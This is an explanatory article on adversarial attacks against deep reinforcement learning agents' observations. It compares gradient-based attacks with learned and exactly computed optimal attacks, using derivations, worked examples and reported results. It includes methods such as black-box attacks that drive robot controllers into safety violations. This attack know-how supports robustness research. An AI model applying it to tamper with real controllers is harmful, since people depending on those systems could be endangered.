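# Optimal and gradient-based attacks on deep reinforcement learning policies, compared by loss of discounted return

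## Attacks on what an agent observes, and what the comparison asks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network to choose an action from an observation, such as the pixels of a video game or the joint angles of a simulated robot. Researchers first noticed in image classifiers that a change to the input too small for a person to see can completely change a neural network's output. The networks used in deep reinforcement learning share this weakness, so someone who can tamper with an agent's observations can make it act badly without altering the agent or its surroundings.

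An attacker can work step by step, each time following a gradient through the victim's network to a small change that disturbs the next action, or plan over the whole episode, passing up some damage now to do more later. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compared the two methods on four small control tasks and reported that the planning attacker consistently did more damage. Understanding that result, and later ones on larger tasks, requires a few terms.

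### Policies, values and discounted return

An agent's task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state.

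An episode yields a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Its discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Take three steps with rewards of 2, 0 and 5, and γ = 0.9. The return is 2 + 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 6.05. An attack that costs the agent only its last reward brings the return down to 2, which is a loss of 4.05, or 67%. Russo and Proutiere set γ to 0.99 in every task, so that a reward a hundred steps away still counts for a little over a third of its face value. With a discount that mild, an attacker has good reason to care about what happens much later in the episode.

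The value V(s) of a policy is the average discounted return that it earns from state s onwards. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the average discounted return if the agent first takes action a, whatever its policy recommends, and follows the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with the sum running over all next states s′.

The Q-value is based on the assumption that the agent returns to its normal behavior after action a. Much of the disagreement over the two kinds of attack depends on this assumption.

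Four training algorithms come up repeatedly. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the Q-value of every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. DRQN adds a recurrent layer to DQN so that earlier observations can influence the current choice. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) suits continuous actions such as motor torques. It trains an actor network that outputs a single action and a critic network that estimates that action's Q-value. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an actor that outputs a probability distribution over actions, and limits how far each update can shift that distribution. These algorithms can train attackers as well as victims, and Russo and Proutiere used DDPG for both.

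### What the attacker may do

The attacker acts at test time, after training is over and the victim's policy is fixed. At each step, the attacker sees the true state s and chooses a substitute ŝ to show the victim. The victim draws its action from π(· | ŝ), but the next state and the reward depend on the true state s and that action. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in the slides for their conference talk *Optimal attacks on Reinforcement Learning policies*, liken this to a man-in-the-middle attack in computer security, where someone intercepts messages and passes on altered ones.

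In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS readings. A false reading does not change the car's position, but it may cause the car to steer into a wall. Similarly, changing a few pixels on a video game's screen does not move the ball in the game's memory.

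The attacker's only constraint is that the distance between s and ŝ may not exceed the budget ε. Russo and Proutiere mostly use Euclidean distance, while work on images often limits the change to any single pixel, so the same ε = 0.05 in two papers may allow quite different attacks. The budget applies to each step separately. Any unused budget is lost, so the attacker has no reason to leave an observation unchanged unless the true one already serves its purpose.

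In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that a perturbation budget as small as ε = 0.001, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1, often cut an Atari agent's score by half or more. Neighbouring shades on an ordinary 8-bit screen are about 0.004 apart, so the altered image is indistinguishable from the original on such a screen.

The attacker can still affect the environment only through the actions the victim chooses. If the victim would act the same way on every observation within ε of the true one, no attack can change what happens at that step. Russo and Proutiere use this to derive an upper bound on the loss, which shrinks as the victim's policy becomes smoother, meaning that nearby observations lead to more similar actions.

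Attackers can also tamper with things other than observations. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies four points in each step where an outsider can intervene: the state of the environment, the observation sent to the victim, the action the victim sends back, and the reward. Replacing the victim's action controls its behavior much more directly than misleading it does. Attacks on the dynamics, which might push a walking robot or change its mass, alter the true state and would hurt even an agent with perfect sensors. Tampering with rewards or training data works while the victim is still learning, but a victim with a fixed policy no longer responds to rewards. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the case of a rival in a two-player game, who can beat a well-trained opponent simply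 by playing in a way designed to confuse it.

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows as well as in what it may change. A white-box attacker can access the victim's network and compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker cannot. Papers differ over the details. In Russo and Proutiere's work, a white-box attacker also knows the environment's dynamics and rewards, which are needed to calculate the best attack exactly, while a black-box attacker learns from the states and rewards it observes. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives its white-box attacker the victim's policy but not the dynamics. The black-box attacker of Huang and colleagues trains a separate agent on the same game, computes gradients on that agent, and uses the resulting perturbations against the victim. These perturbations often fooled the victim, but they were less effective the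 less the attacker knew about the victim's training.

The comparison is a little awkward because the two attackers have different kinds of access. The gradient-based attacker normally has the weights of the victim's networks, and its only information about the environment is what those networks have learned. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning may know nothing about the weights, but it can practise in the environment, for 40,000 to 60,000 steps in Russo and Proutiere's four control tasks. Neither has strictly more information, so when one does better, the result partly reflects which kind of access is more useful in that task.

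### From image classifiers to agents

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, images altered imperceptibly so that a classifier mislabels them. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published the fast gradient sign method, which produces such images with little computation. It calculates how the classifier's error depends on each pixel, then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error.

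Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2017 paper by Huang and colleagues that applied the method to agents. This best-action attack treats the victim's preferred action as if it were the correct label and perturbs the image to make that action less likely. Huang and colleagues tried it on four Atari games and three training algorithms, and performance fell significantly in all of them. In the same year, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, by Kos and Dawn Song, applied gradient-sign perturbations to an agent that plays Pong.

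*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) points out a flaw in the analogy with classification. A classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog is as wrong as one that answers "truck", but some of an agent's mistakes lose much more return than others. Making the best action less likely may only push the victim to the second-best, which loses almost no return. The paper's alternative is the worst-action attack, which uses the critic to find the action with the lowest Q-value and steers the victim towards it.

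Russo and Proutiere objected in 2019 that this still does not minimise the victim's return. The critic's Q-values estimate the return after one bad action if the victim is not attacked again, but the attacker intends to keep deceiving it at later steps. To do the most harm, an attacker needs the Q-values of the victim under attack, which depend on the attacker's own future choices.

An attack that plans ahead can cause much more loss than the worst-action attack, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attacker can mislead a robot into one of two wrong turns. The left turn reduces its return by 3 and leads into a corridor where no observation within ε would mislead it again. The right turn reduces its return by only 1 if the robot then acts normally, but it leads along a ledge, where one more false observation would lose another 10. The critic assigns the left turn a lower value, so the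 worst-action attack sends the robot left, for a loss of 3. An attacker who plans ahead sends it right and, with γ = 0.9, causes a discounted loss of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Planning gains little where there are no such ledges, or where the critic's ranking of actions still holds under attack. Only experiments can show how often real tasks contain states like the ledge.

Russo and Proutiere addressed this by posing the attack as an MDP whose actions are the false observations the attacker may show. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) had already trained an attacker with a long-term aim in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*. They attached a small perturbing network to a Pong agent and trained it, using gradients through the victim, until the agent pursued a goal the attackers chose, which was to hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line. Much like the later attackers, that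 network optimised a reward over time. Russo and Proutiere added the general formulation, the aim of minimising the victim's return, and a direct comparison with gradient methods on that measure.

Zhang and colleagues developed an equivalent formulation in 2020. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trained attackers against simulated robots. Sun and colleagues then proposed a more efficient version for victims that see images, where the number of possible false observations is enormous. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a gradient-based attack that works through the critic, and describes trained attackers as the black-box alternative.

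### The question, and the word "optimal"

Given the same victim and the same ε, which attacker lowers the average discounted return more, and why?

An optimal attack is an exact solution of the attacker's decision problem. By definition, it leaves the victim with the lowest expected discounted return possible within the attacker's budget, so a gradient-based attack with the same budget can at best match it. But exact solutions are practical only when the states are few enough to list and the attacker knows the dynamics. In larger tasks, researchers train a neural network on the same decision problem, which gives a learned attack. This attack may miss the optimum because training stopped too early, exploration missed the most damaging states, or the space of possible perturbations was too large to search. A learned attack can therefore reduce the victim's return less than a gradient-based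 one does, without contradicting the theory that an exact solution is at least as damaging as either.

Papers blur this distinction by using "optimal" in several senses. Pattanaik and colleagues call their gradient-based attack optimal, meaning that its objective, if fully minimised, makes the worst action as likely as possible at the current step. Russo and Proutiere use the word both for exact solutions and for the networks they trained with DDPG. In all four control tasks where their "optimal" attack came out ahead, it was a trained network. The proceedings version (Russo and Proutière, 2021) is more carefully titled *Towards Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Zhang and colleagues (2021) put the word in quotation marks and concede that an attacker built on a neural network is "no longer optimal". Sun and colleagues speak of an "optimal formulation", meaning that a perfect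 solution to the stated objective would be an optimal attack, but they leave open whether training finds that solution.

The label "optimal" can be badly misleading. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested several attacks on agents that control simulated bodies from camera images, all with the same per-pixel limit of 8/255. One baseline, a learned attack adapted from Zhang and colleagues' method, is called OPTIMAL in the comparison. On a task called Reacher Hard, it left the victim with an average reward of 592.64, while the paper's new attack left the victim with 0.3.

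## Building the gradient-based attacker

Building a gradient-based attack involves four choices. The attacker picks an objective, which is the change it wants in the victim's next action, and a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation. It also chooses how many gradient steps to take on each observation and which network supplies the gradient. The usual names for these attacks describe only the objective, but any of the other choices can determine whether the attack works.

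### The objective

The best-action attack of Huang and colleagues needs only the victim's policy network. Let a* be the action the victim is most likely to take at the true state s. The attacker's problem is to

minimise π(a* | ŝ) over every ŝ within ε of s.

A DQN victim outputs Q-values instead of probabilities, so the attacker converts them with a softmax, which exponentiates each value and divides each result by their sum. The victim never uses these probabilities, so the attack changes its action only when another action's Q-value exceeds that of a*.

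The worst-action attack also needs a critic, to identify its target action a_w. The attacker's problem is to

minimise −log π(a_w | ŝ) over every ŝ within ε of s.

For a DQN victim, one network serves as both policy and critic. Pattanaik and colleagues assume that training has brought its Q-values close to the optimal ones. Tabular Q-learning converges to the optimal values given unlimited training, but they acknowledge that there is no general proof of this for neural networks.

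With only two actions, the best-action and worst-action objectives coincide, because lowering the probability of the preferred action raises the probability of the other by the same amount. Both gradients therefore point in the same direction. Cartpole is a two-action task in which the victim pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. Pattanaik and colleagues' attack still did more damage there than Huang and colleagues' attack, so its advantage must come from something other than the objective, most likely how it chooses its step length.

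Both objectives also need a finite list of actions to compare. A DDPG agent offers neither a list nor a probability to push down. Against such victims, the worst-action attack drops the target action and lowers the critic's value directly:

minimise Q(s, π(ŝ)) over every ŝ within ε of s.

The critic still receives the true state s, which the false observation leaves unchanged. In their published gradient, Pattanaik and colleagues mistakenly differentiate Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), which adds a term for how the value changes with the state itself. That term pulls the search towards observations of low-value states, even though a false observation of such a state does not put the agent in it. Zhang and colleagues removed the term and found the corrected attack more successful.

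Zhang and colleagues also proposed the action-difference attack, which needs the victim's policy network but no critic. Their PPO victims draw each action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a covariance matrix Σ that is the same in every state. The attacker's problem is to

maximise (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) over every ŝ within ε of s.

When Σ is diagonal, this expression divides the squared change in each motor command by that command's variance, then sums the results. A shift therefore counts for more in commands that the victim normally varies less. For DDPG, Σ is the identity matrix, so the objective is the squared distance between the two actions.

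This objective is motivated by an upper bound on the victim's loss, which grows with the distance between the victim's action distributions at s and ŝ. But raising the upper bound does not guarantee a large loss. For example, a walking robot may lose little if a false observation makes it swing an arm. The objective also needs adjusting for DQN victims, which do not output an action distribution. Their chosen action either changes or stays the same, and this binary outcome has no useful gradient, so the attacker has to use softmax probabilities instead.

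All of these objectives account for only one step ahead. Gradient-based attackers can plan further ahead when they know enough about the environment. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) attacked a controller that swings a pendulum upright. They had differentiable formulas for the reward and the pendulum's motion, so they could follow the gradient of the return through a simulated sequence of steps. They optimised the perturbations over four windows of 50 steps each, so the attacker could plan ahead within each window without reinforcement learning. Few tasks allow this approach, and for Pong they instead maximised the change in the victim's output at each step.

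### The norm, and a worked example

Suppose the attacker wants to lower some quantity J, and g is the gradient of J at the true state. A small perturbation δ changes J by about g·δ. Under the maximum norm, each coordinate may move by up to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker moves every coordinate the full distance in whichever direction lowers J:

δ = −ε sign(g), which changes J by about −ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …).

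This is the fast gradient sign step. Under the Euclidean norm, the coordinates share one budget, and the best small step follows the gradient:

δ = −ε g/‖g‖, which changes J by about −ε‖g‖.

A victim with two actions and a state of two numbers shows the difference. Let z be the victim's score for action A minus its score for action B, with

z = 4x₁ − 6x₂,

so that the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the state (0.50, 0.20), z = 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, and the victim prefers A with probability 0.69. The gradient of z is (4, −6). To lower z, the sign step reduces x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, which takes 10ε off z.

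With ε = 0.05, the victim sees (0.45, 0.25), so z = 0.3 and the probability of A is 0.57. A victim that samples its actions will choose B somewhat more often, but one that always takes the more probable action behaves as before. With ε = 0.10, the victim sees (0.40, 0.30), z falls to −0.2, and B becomes the more probable action. This switch happens when 10ε exceeds 0.8, so the threshold is ε = 0.08.

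Under the Euclidean norm, a perturbation of length ε can reduce z by at most ε × √(4² + 6²), or about 7.21ε. The threshold is therefore 0.8/7.21, or about 0.111. A Euclidean budget of 0.10 can only lower z to about 0.08, which leaves the action unchanged, although a budget of 0.10 was enough to change it under the maximum norm.

The gap widens as the number of coordinates grows, because a sign step of ε in n coordinates has Euclidean length ε√n. One 84 × 84 game image has 7,056 pixels, whose square root is 84, so a sign step of 0.01 per pixel has length 0.84. Thousands of individually harmless changes add up in the victim's output.

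The norm also affects what the perturbation looks like. In Barbara and colleagues' Pong experiments, the Euclidean attacks that beat their smoother agents had a visible pattern. They made the opponent's paddle appear in the wrong place, obscured the puck's exact position, and altered the white boundary walls. The maximum-norm attacks had no clear structure. This makes sense because a Euclidean attacker gains by concentrating its budget on the most influential pixels, while a maximum-norm attacker gains nothing by leaving a pixel unchanged if it has any effect.

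A value of ε is also hard to interpret without the units of the state. Zhang and colleagues rescale each coordinate of a robot's state before applying the limit. Without rescaling, the same ε limits changes to positions, angles and speeds, so it may allow a negligible change in one sensor's reading and a very large change in another's.

### One gradient step or many

The victim in the example is linear, so a single step finds the best possible perturbation. In a neural network, the gradient at s describes the output reliably only near s, so the output after a full step of ε may be quite different from what the gradient predicts. For example, a victim's z might start at 0.2, fall by 0.1 for every 0.01 of step length until the step reaches 0.04, and then rise at the same rate. A step of 0.04 gives z = −0.2 and switches the action, but a step of 0.10 gives z = 0.4, which puts the victim further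 from switching than it was before the attack.

Pattanaik and colleagues guard against overshooting by computing the gradient's direction once and then trying several random distances along it. For each candidate observation, they check which action the victim would take and look up that action's Q-value at the true state. They keep the candidate with the lowest value. This requires only a few extra passes through the networks. On Cartpole and MountainCar, this attack did more damage than a version that followed the gradient for the same number of steps and used the final observation. Sampling random noise repeatedly and keeping the best candidate also did more damage than that version. States in these tasks have only four and two coordinates, respectively, so random samples cover the permitted region well, though they would cover very little of it for an image.

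Russo and Proutiere left this guard out. They took the gradient from Pattanaik and colleagues' method but always moved the full distance ε to save computation. Their gradient-based attacker therefore searched less carefully than the original, and this shortcut may explain some of their learned attack's advantage over it. The problem may have been worse in their two continuous-action tasks. If they used Pattanaik and colleagues' formula there as published, the attacker followed a partly wrong direction and never checked whether the resulting action was bad.

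Projected gradient descent deals with curvature by taking several small steps and computing a new gradient after each one. In the maximum norm, the update is

ŝₖ₊₁ = Π(ŝₖ − η sign(∇J(ŝₖ))), starting from ŝ₀ = s,

where η is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its true value back to the limit. In Zhang and colleagues' attack on Atari agents, J is log π(a* | ŝ), which makes this a multi-step best-action attack, and η is typically ε/K for K steps.

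With that step size, a coordinate can reach its limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step, so one early move in the wrong direction puts the limit out of reach. Raising K only divides the same total distance into smaller steps. A larger η lets the search reverse a wrong move and still reach the limit, and the projection keeps the perturbation within the budget.

Zhang and colleagues tried 50 steps instead of 10 against their most resistant Atari agents, and reward fell no further. This is weak evidence that 10 steps are enough in general, because they had proved that no permitted perturbation could change any of their Pong agent's actions in the test episodes, so more steps could not have helped against that agent.

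Extra steps also cannot help a search that has settled into a poor local minimum. A restart repeats the search from a random point within the budget, and the attacker keeps the result with the best objective value. Zhang and colleagues' 50-step test did not include restarts, so it gives little evidence about whether restarts would have found a perturbation worse for the victim. Restarts require many gradient computations. Ten steps from each of five starting points take 50 per observation, or 50,000 over an episode of 1,000 steps.

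A random start is essential for the action-difference attack. When ŝ = s, the difference between the two actions is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and a search that starts there never moves. Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding random noise to every step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

Gradients can also vanish when the victim gives one action nearly all the probability. In the two-action example, the gradient of log π(A | ŝ) is the gradient of z multiplied by the probability of B. That probability is 0.31 at z = 0.8, but about two in a billion at z = 20. In the latter case, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of A to exactly 1, and the computed gradient is either zero or mostly rounding error. Taking its sign does not recover the lost direction. An attacker can avoid this by lowering z directly. The worst-action loss, −log π(a_w | ŝ), is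 less affected because its gradient is strongest when a_w is very unlikely. Russo and Proutiere chose larger networks for their victims partly because of a related concern that gradient methods may fail on small ones.

These failures are easy to mistake for a robust victim, since the return barely falls in each case. Comparing the objective before and after the search shows whether the search made any progress. Another quick test is to compare the attack with random noise of the same size. A gradient-based attack that does no better than noise is probably broken. The best achievable value of the objective should also never get worse as ε grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. The return is less reliable for this check, since success at each step does not guarantee a lower return over the episode.

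### Where the gradient comes from

The worst-action attack usually uses the critic the victim trained with. That critic may be inaccurate for actions the victim rarely took, which are often the ones an attacker cares about. PPO victims are harder to attack this way because their critic estimates only the value of a state, V(s), and takes no action as input. Some attackers instead search for an observation with a low V(ŝ), but this repeats the cliff mistake. The search finds an observation of a bad situation, but the action the victim would take there may be good in its real situation. Zhang and colleagues tried this attack on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot. Its average reward was 4,620 without an attack, 4,589 under this attack and 4,480 under random noise.

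Their alternative, Robust Sarsa, trains a new critic specifically for the attack. The attacker runs the fixed victim without perturbations and records each state s, action a and reward r, followed by the next state s′ and next action a′. (The name Sarsa comes from this sequence.) The new critic minimises the sum, over the recorded steps, of

[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ max [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²,

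where the maximum runs over actions â close to a, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term makes the critic's value for each step agree with the reward plus its discounted value for the next step. The second penalises sharp changes in value between nearly identical actions. Without it, the critic may contain a narrow dip that reflects no real loss, and the attack would steer the victim straight into that dip. Zhang and colleagues start with a tiny neighbourhood around each action and widen it during training. They then freeze the critic and search for the ŝ that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)), as in the continuous worst-action attack.

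They tested the smoothness penalty by leaving it out. Against a standard PPO agent controlling Hopper, a one-legged robot, the attack left an average reward of 2,757 without the penalty and 779 with it. Against a DDPG agent balancing an inverted pendulum, the attack left the full reward of 1,000 without the penalty and 92 with it. But the penalty weakened the attack on Humanoid, a larger two-legged robot, where the PPO agent kept a reward of 716 without it and 1,036 with it.

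Robust Sarsa needs more access than the other gradient-based attacks. The attacker needs the victim's policy network for the final search and must also watch the victim collect rewards in the environment. Zhang and colleagues trained critics with several values of λ and kept the one that produced the strongest attack, which requires further trial runs. The new critic is trained on unperturbed episodes so, like the victim's own critic, it does not account for later attacks. Zhang and colleagues also combined Robust Sarsa with the action-difference attack by minimising a weighted sum of the two losses, again trying several weights and reporting the lowest reward.

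An attacker without the victim's network can take gradients from a substitute, as Huang and colleagues did by training another agent on the same game. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacks controllers trained to earn reward while obeying safety limits, such as a speed limit. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of a controller operating normally and its own copy of the task environment. It has no access to the victim's weights, gradients or critic, and never tests a perturbation on the victim before using it.

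The attacker builds three models. A dynamics model learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. A surrogate policy learns the task in the attacker's own environment, over two rounds of 6,000 steps. A constraint model learns to give low scores to observations from the recordings and high scores to those that the surrogate reaches in training. The surrogate also learns to avoid observations with high scores. The constraint model never receives a label for a real safety violation, so the attacker must assume that whatever the safe controller avoids is often unsafe.

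At each step, the attacker chooses the perturbation δ that maximises

c(f(o, π̂(o + δ))),

where o is the true observation, π̂ is the surrogate policy, f is the dynamics model and c is the constraint score. The false observation enters only the surrogate, while the dynamics model receives the true one, for the same reason that a critic should. The gradient runs back through all three models. Fan and colleagues take 25 sign steps of 0.05ε, so a coordinate can travel from its true value to the limit in 20 steps and has five left over for corrections.

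In simulation, this attack caused more safety violations than random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. In seven of those, it also beat attacks that used the victim's own critics. When Fan and colleagues instead used recorded episodes from a different controller trained on the same task, the median attack was about as damaging as one built from the victim's own episodes.

These results concern safety and provide little evidence about return loss. In a simulated driving task, average violations per episode rose from 0.01 to 11.93 at the largest budget, but average return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. On a drone task, both the victim's return and its violations rose with the budget. To reduce return, an attacker would have to replace the constraint score with an estimate of future reward, a version that Fan and colleagues did not test.

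Fan and colleagues also used a small wheeled robot on an indoor track to measure how much attacks weaken when they use a surrogate's gradients instead of the victim's. They scored each run by the percentage of its 300 steps on which the robot broke a speed or turning limit or had already left the track. An action-difference attack scored 83.9% with the victim's gradients and 34.7% with the surrogate's. The attack using their own objective fell only from 81.9% to 65.2%, a difference that could be due to chance because only five runs used the victim's gradients.

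Access to the victim's critic helped the attacker much less on this robot. The critic's output barely changed within the attack budget, and following its gradient mainly made the robot slow down. The critic-based attack scored 22.5% and drove the robot off the track in three of ten runs, compared with 17 of 19 for the attack built from recordings.

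## Computing the optimal attack exactly in a small task

When a task has few enough states to list, an attacker who knows the dynamics and the victim's policy can compute the optimal attack exactly by planning all its false observations together.

### The attack MDP

While the victim's policy stays fixed, the victim is just another part of the attacker's environment. Showing the observation ŝ in state s leads to each next state with a fixed probability, as an action does in any MDP. Russo and Proutiere and Zhang and colleagues both use this to write the attacker's task as an MDP in its own right:

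- The states, the distribution over starting states and the discount factor γ are those of the victim's task.
- The attacker's actions in state s are the observations it may show there. This set, B(s), contains every ŝ within ε of s, including s itself.
- The probability of each next state is an average over the victim's possible actions: P̄(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a).
- The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's average reward: r̄(s, ŝ) = −Σ π(a | ŝ) r(s, a).

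Both sums run over the victim's actions a, and the false observation appears only inside π. An attacker with a different aim needs only a different reward. For example, to make a controller waste energy, Russo and Proutiere suggest rewarding the attacker in proportion to a², the energy spent on action a.

An attack χ assigns one allowed observation χ(s) to each state s. Zhang and colleagues prove that solving this MDP gives the optimal attack. By the standard theory of MDPs, a single attack of this form therefore minimises the return from every starting state, and the attacker gains nothing by randomising or remembering earlier steps.

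Let V(s; χ) be the victim's average discounted return from state s under attack χ, and W(s; χ) the attacker's. At every step the attacker receives the negative of the victim's reward, so

W(s; χ) = −V(s; χ).

A matching relation holds for Q-values. Let Q(s, a; χ) be the victim's average discounted return if it takes action a in state s and the attack continues from the next step. The attacker's value for showing ŝ now and following χ afterwards is

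W(s, ŝ; χ) = r̄(s, ŝ) + γ Σ P̄(s′ | s, ŝ) W(s′; χ).

Substituting the definitions of r̄ and P̄, and −V for W, gives

W(s, ŝ; χ) = −Σ π(a | ŝ) [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′; χ)] = −Σ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a; χ).

The 2019 preprint has a stray minus sign before r̄ in this derivation, but its final formula is correct. For a deterministic victim, the relation becomes W(s, ŝ; χ) = −Q(s, π(ŝ); χ). Any two false observations that lead to the same action are equally good for the attacker, so it only has to compare the actions it can induce. In Atari, there are at most 18 of these, even though each screen has thousands of pixels.

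### Solving it by repeated sweeps

Zhang and colleagues solve the attack MDP with a Bellman operator, a rule that turns one estimate of the victim's values into a better one:

(TV)(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

The operator T takes a minimum over allowed observations, whereas the operator used to train an ordinary agent takes a maximum over the agent's actions. The victim's values under the optimal attack are the only set of values that T leaves unchanged.

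The attacker can start from any estimate and apply T until the values converge. Suppose two estimates differ by at most D in any state. For a fixed ŝ, the expressions inside the minimum then differ by at most γD, because next-state values enter as an average multiplied by γ. Since this bound holds for every ŝ, the minimums also differ by at most γD. Each sweep over the states therefore multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Reducing the error tenfold takes at most 22 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 230 at γ = 0.99.

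In each state, the optimal attacker then shows the agent an observation that attains the minimum. Finding this attack does not require listing every possible attack. On a 6 × 6 grid where the attacker may report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one, there are more than 10²¹ attacks, but one sweep compares only about 150 observations.

Some solvers require the same list of actions in every state. Zhang and colleagues handle this by letting the attacker choose any state as its false observation and imposing a large penalty for those outside B(s). The penalty has to outweigh everything the attacker could gain by choosing such a state once. If the victim's rewards lie between −20 and 10 and γ = 0.9, any penalty larger than 280 is enough.

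### An example with two decisions

Suppose a deterministic victim starts in state A, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The victim normally takes action g, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. By changing the victim's observation, the attacker can make it take b, which gives 5 and ends the episode, or c, which gives 6 and leads to state C. In C, the victim normally takes the action "safe", which gives 3 and ends the episode, but the attacker can make it take "fall", which gives −20 and ends the episode.

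| State | Action | Q-value if no attack follows | Q-value if the optimal attack follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | g | 10 | 10 |
| A | b | 5 | 5 |
| A | c | 6 + 0.9 × 3 = 8.7 | 6 + 0.9 × (−20) = −12 |
| C | safe | 3 | 3 |
| C | fall | −20 | −20 |

The worst-action attack uses Q-values that assume the victim won't be attacked again. It compares 5 with 8.7 and induces b, so the victim's return is 5. The optimal attack induces c and then "fall", which reduces the return to −12. The worst-action attack would also induce "fall" in C, but it never leads the victim to C.

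Two sweeps of T are enough to find the optimal attack. Without attack, the values are 10 for A and 3 for C. The first sweep lowers them to 5 and −20. The second uses the new value of C and lowers A to 6 − 18 = −12, and a third changes nothing.

The exact answer is also far more informative than a general bound. Russo and Proutiere prove that no attack can lower the value of any state by more than

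2α(R + γV_max)/(1 − γ),

where R is the largest absolute reward, V_max is the largest absolute value without attack, and α is the largest shift in the victim's action probabilities that the attacker can cause. Here α = 1, because the attacker can replace one certain action with another, so the bound is 2 × (20 + 9)/0.1 = 580. The true losses are 22 from A and 23 from C.

The benefit of planning depends on the discount factor. Suppose the fall comes k steps after c, with no reward in between. Inducing c then gives the agent a return of 6 − 20γᵏ, which is lower than the 5 from inducing b only if γᵏ exceeds 0.05. This holds for delays of up to 28 steps at γ = 0.9 and up to 298 at γ = 0.99. For longer delays, the optimal attack induces b, as the worst-action attack does.

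An attack is therefore optimal only for a particular γ. With a delay of 50 steps, the optimal attack at γ = 0.9 causes the immediate loss and leaves a return of 5. This attack looks poor if the experimenter scores it by the plain sum of rewards, because c would have left −14. The attacker should plan with the same γ that the experimenter uses to measure the damage.

### The worst-action attack as the first step towards the optimum

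Policy iteration is another standard way to solve an MDP. It computes the Q-values of a starting policy, switches to the best action in every state according to those Q-values, and repeats with the new policy.

Suppose an attacker runs policy iteration on the attack MDP, starting from no attack, so that χ₀(s) = s. The first Q-values are then the victim's ordinary ones. The first improvement picks, in each state, the ŝ in B(s) that minimises

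Σ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a).

For a deterministic victim, the optimal attack makes the victim take the available action with the lowest Q-value. This is the worst-action attack, but it uses exact Q-values instead of a critic's estimates and an exhaustive search instead of a gradient.

This attack cannot raise the victim's return. The true state s is an allowed observation, so the minimum is at most Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), which is V(s). If the victim receives one false observation and then behaves normally, its return is therefore at most V(s). The same holds at the next state, so a second false observation cannot raise the return. Repeating the argument extends the result to the whole episode, because discounting makes the contribution of the remaining steps arbitrarily small.

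The argument also implies that the critic gives a conservative estimate of the attack's damage. With exact Q-values, the victim's expected return is at most the Q-value that the attack minimised, and often much lower, because the Q-value accounts for only one attacked step and the attack continues after it.

The guarantee covers attackers that minimise the average Q-value, but not those that only raise the probability of the worst action. The two attacks are the same when the victim is deterministic and the attacker can induce its worst action, but they can differ when the victim samples its actions. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 10, 9 and 0, and the victim takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 8.2. A false observation that changes the probabilities to 0.85, 0 and 0.15 makes the worst action more likely but raises the average to 8.5.

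In the example with states A and C, the second round of policy iteration evaluates the victim under the worst-action attack. C is now worth −20, so inducing c leaves the victim with −12, and the attacker switches from b to c. The third round changes nothing, which means the current values satisfy the Bellman equation and the attack is optimal. Policy iteration always reaches an optimal attack in a finite task, because there are finitely many attacks and every change lowers the victim's value in at least one state without raising it in any other.

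After n rounds, the attack does at least as much damage as any attack that falsifies only the next n observations and then stops. So one round, the worst-action attack, does at least as much damage as the best single false observation, which may be a small part of the damage an attacker could do over an episode. Let D be the largest loss that the optimal attack causes from any state. The general theory guarantees that the worst-action attack causes a loss of at least (1 − γ)D from the state where that largest loss occurs, which is only 1% of D at γ = 0.99.

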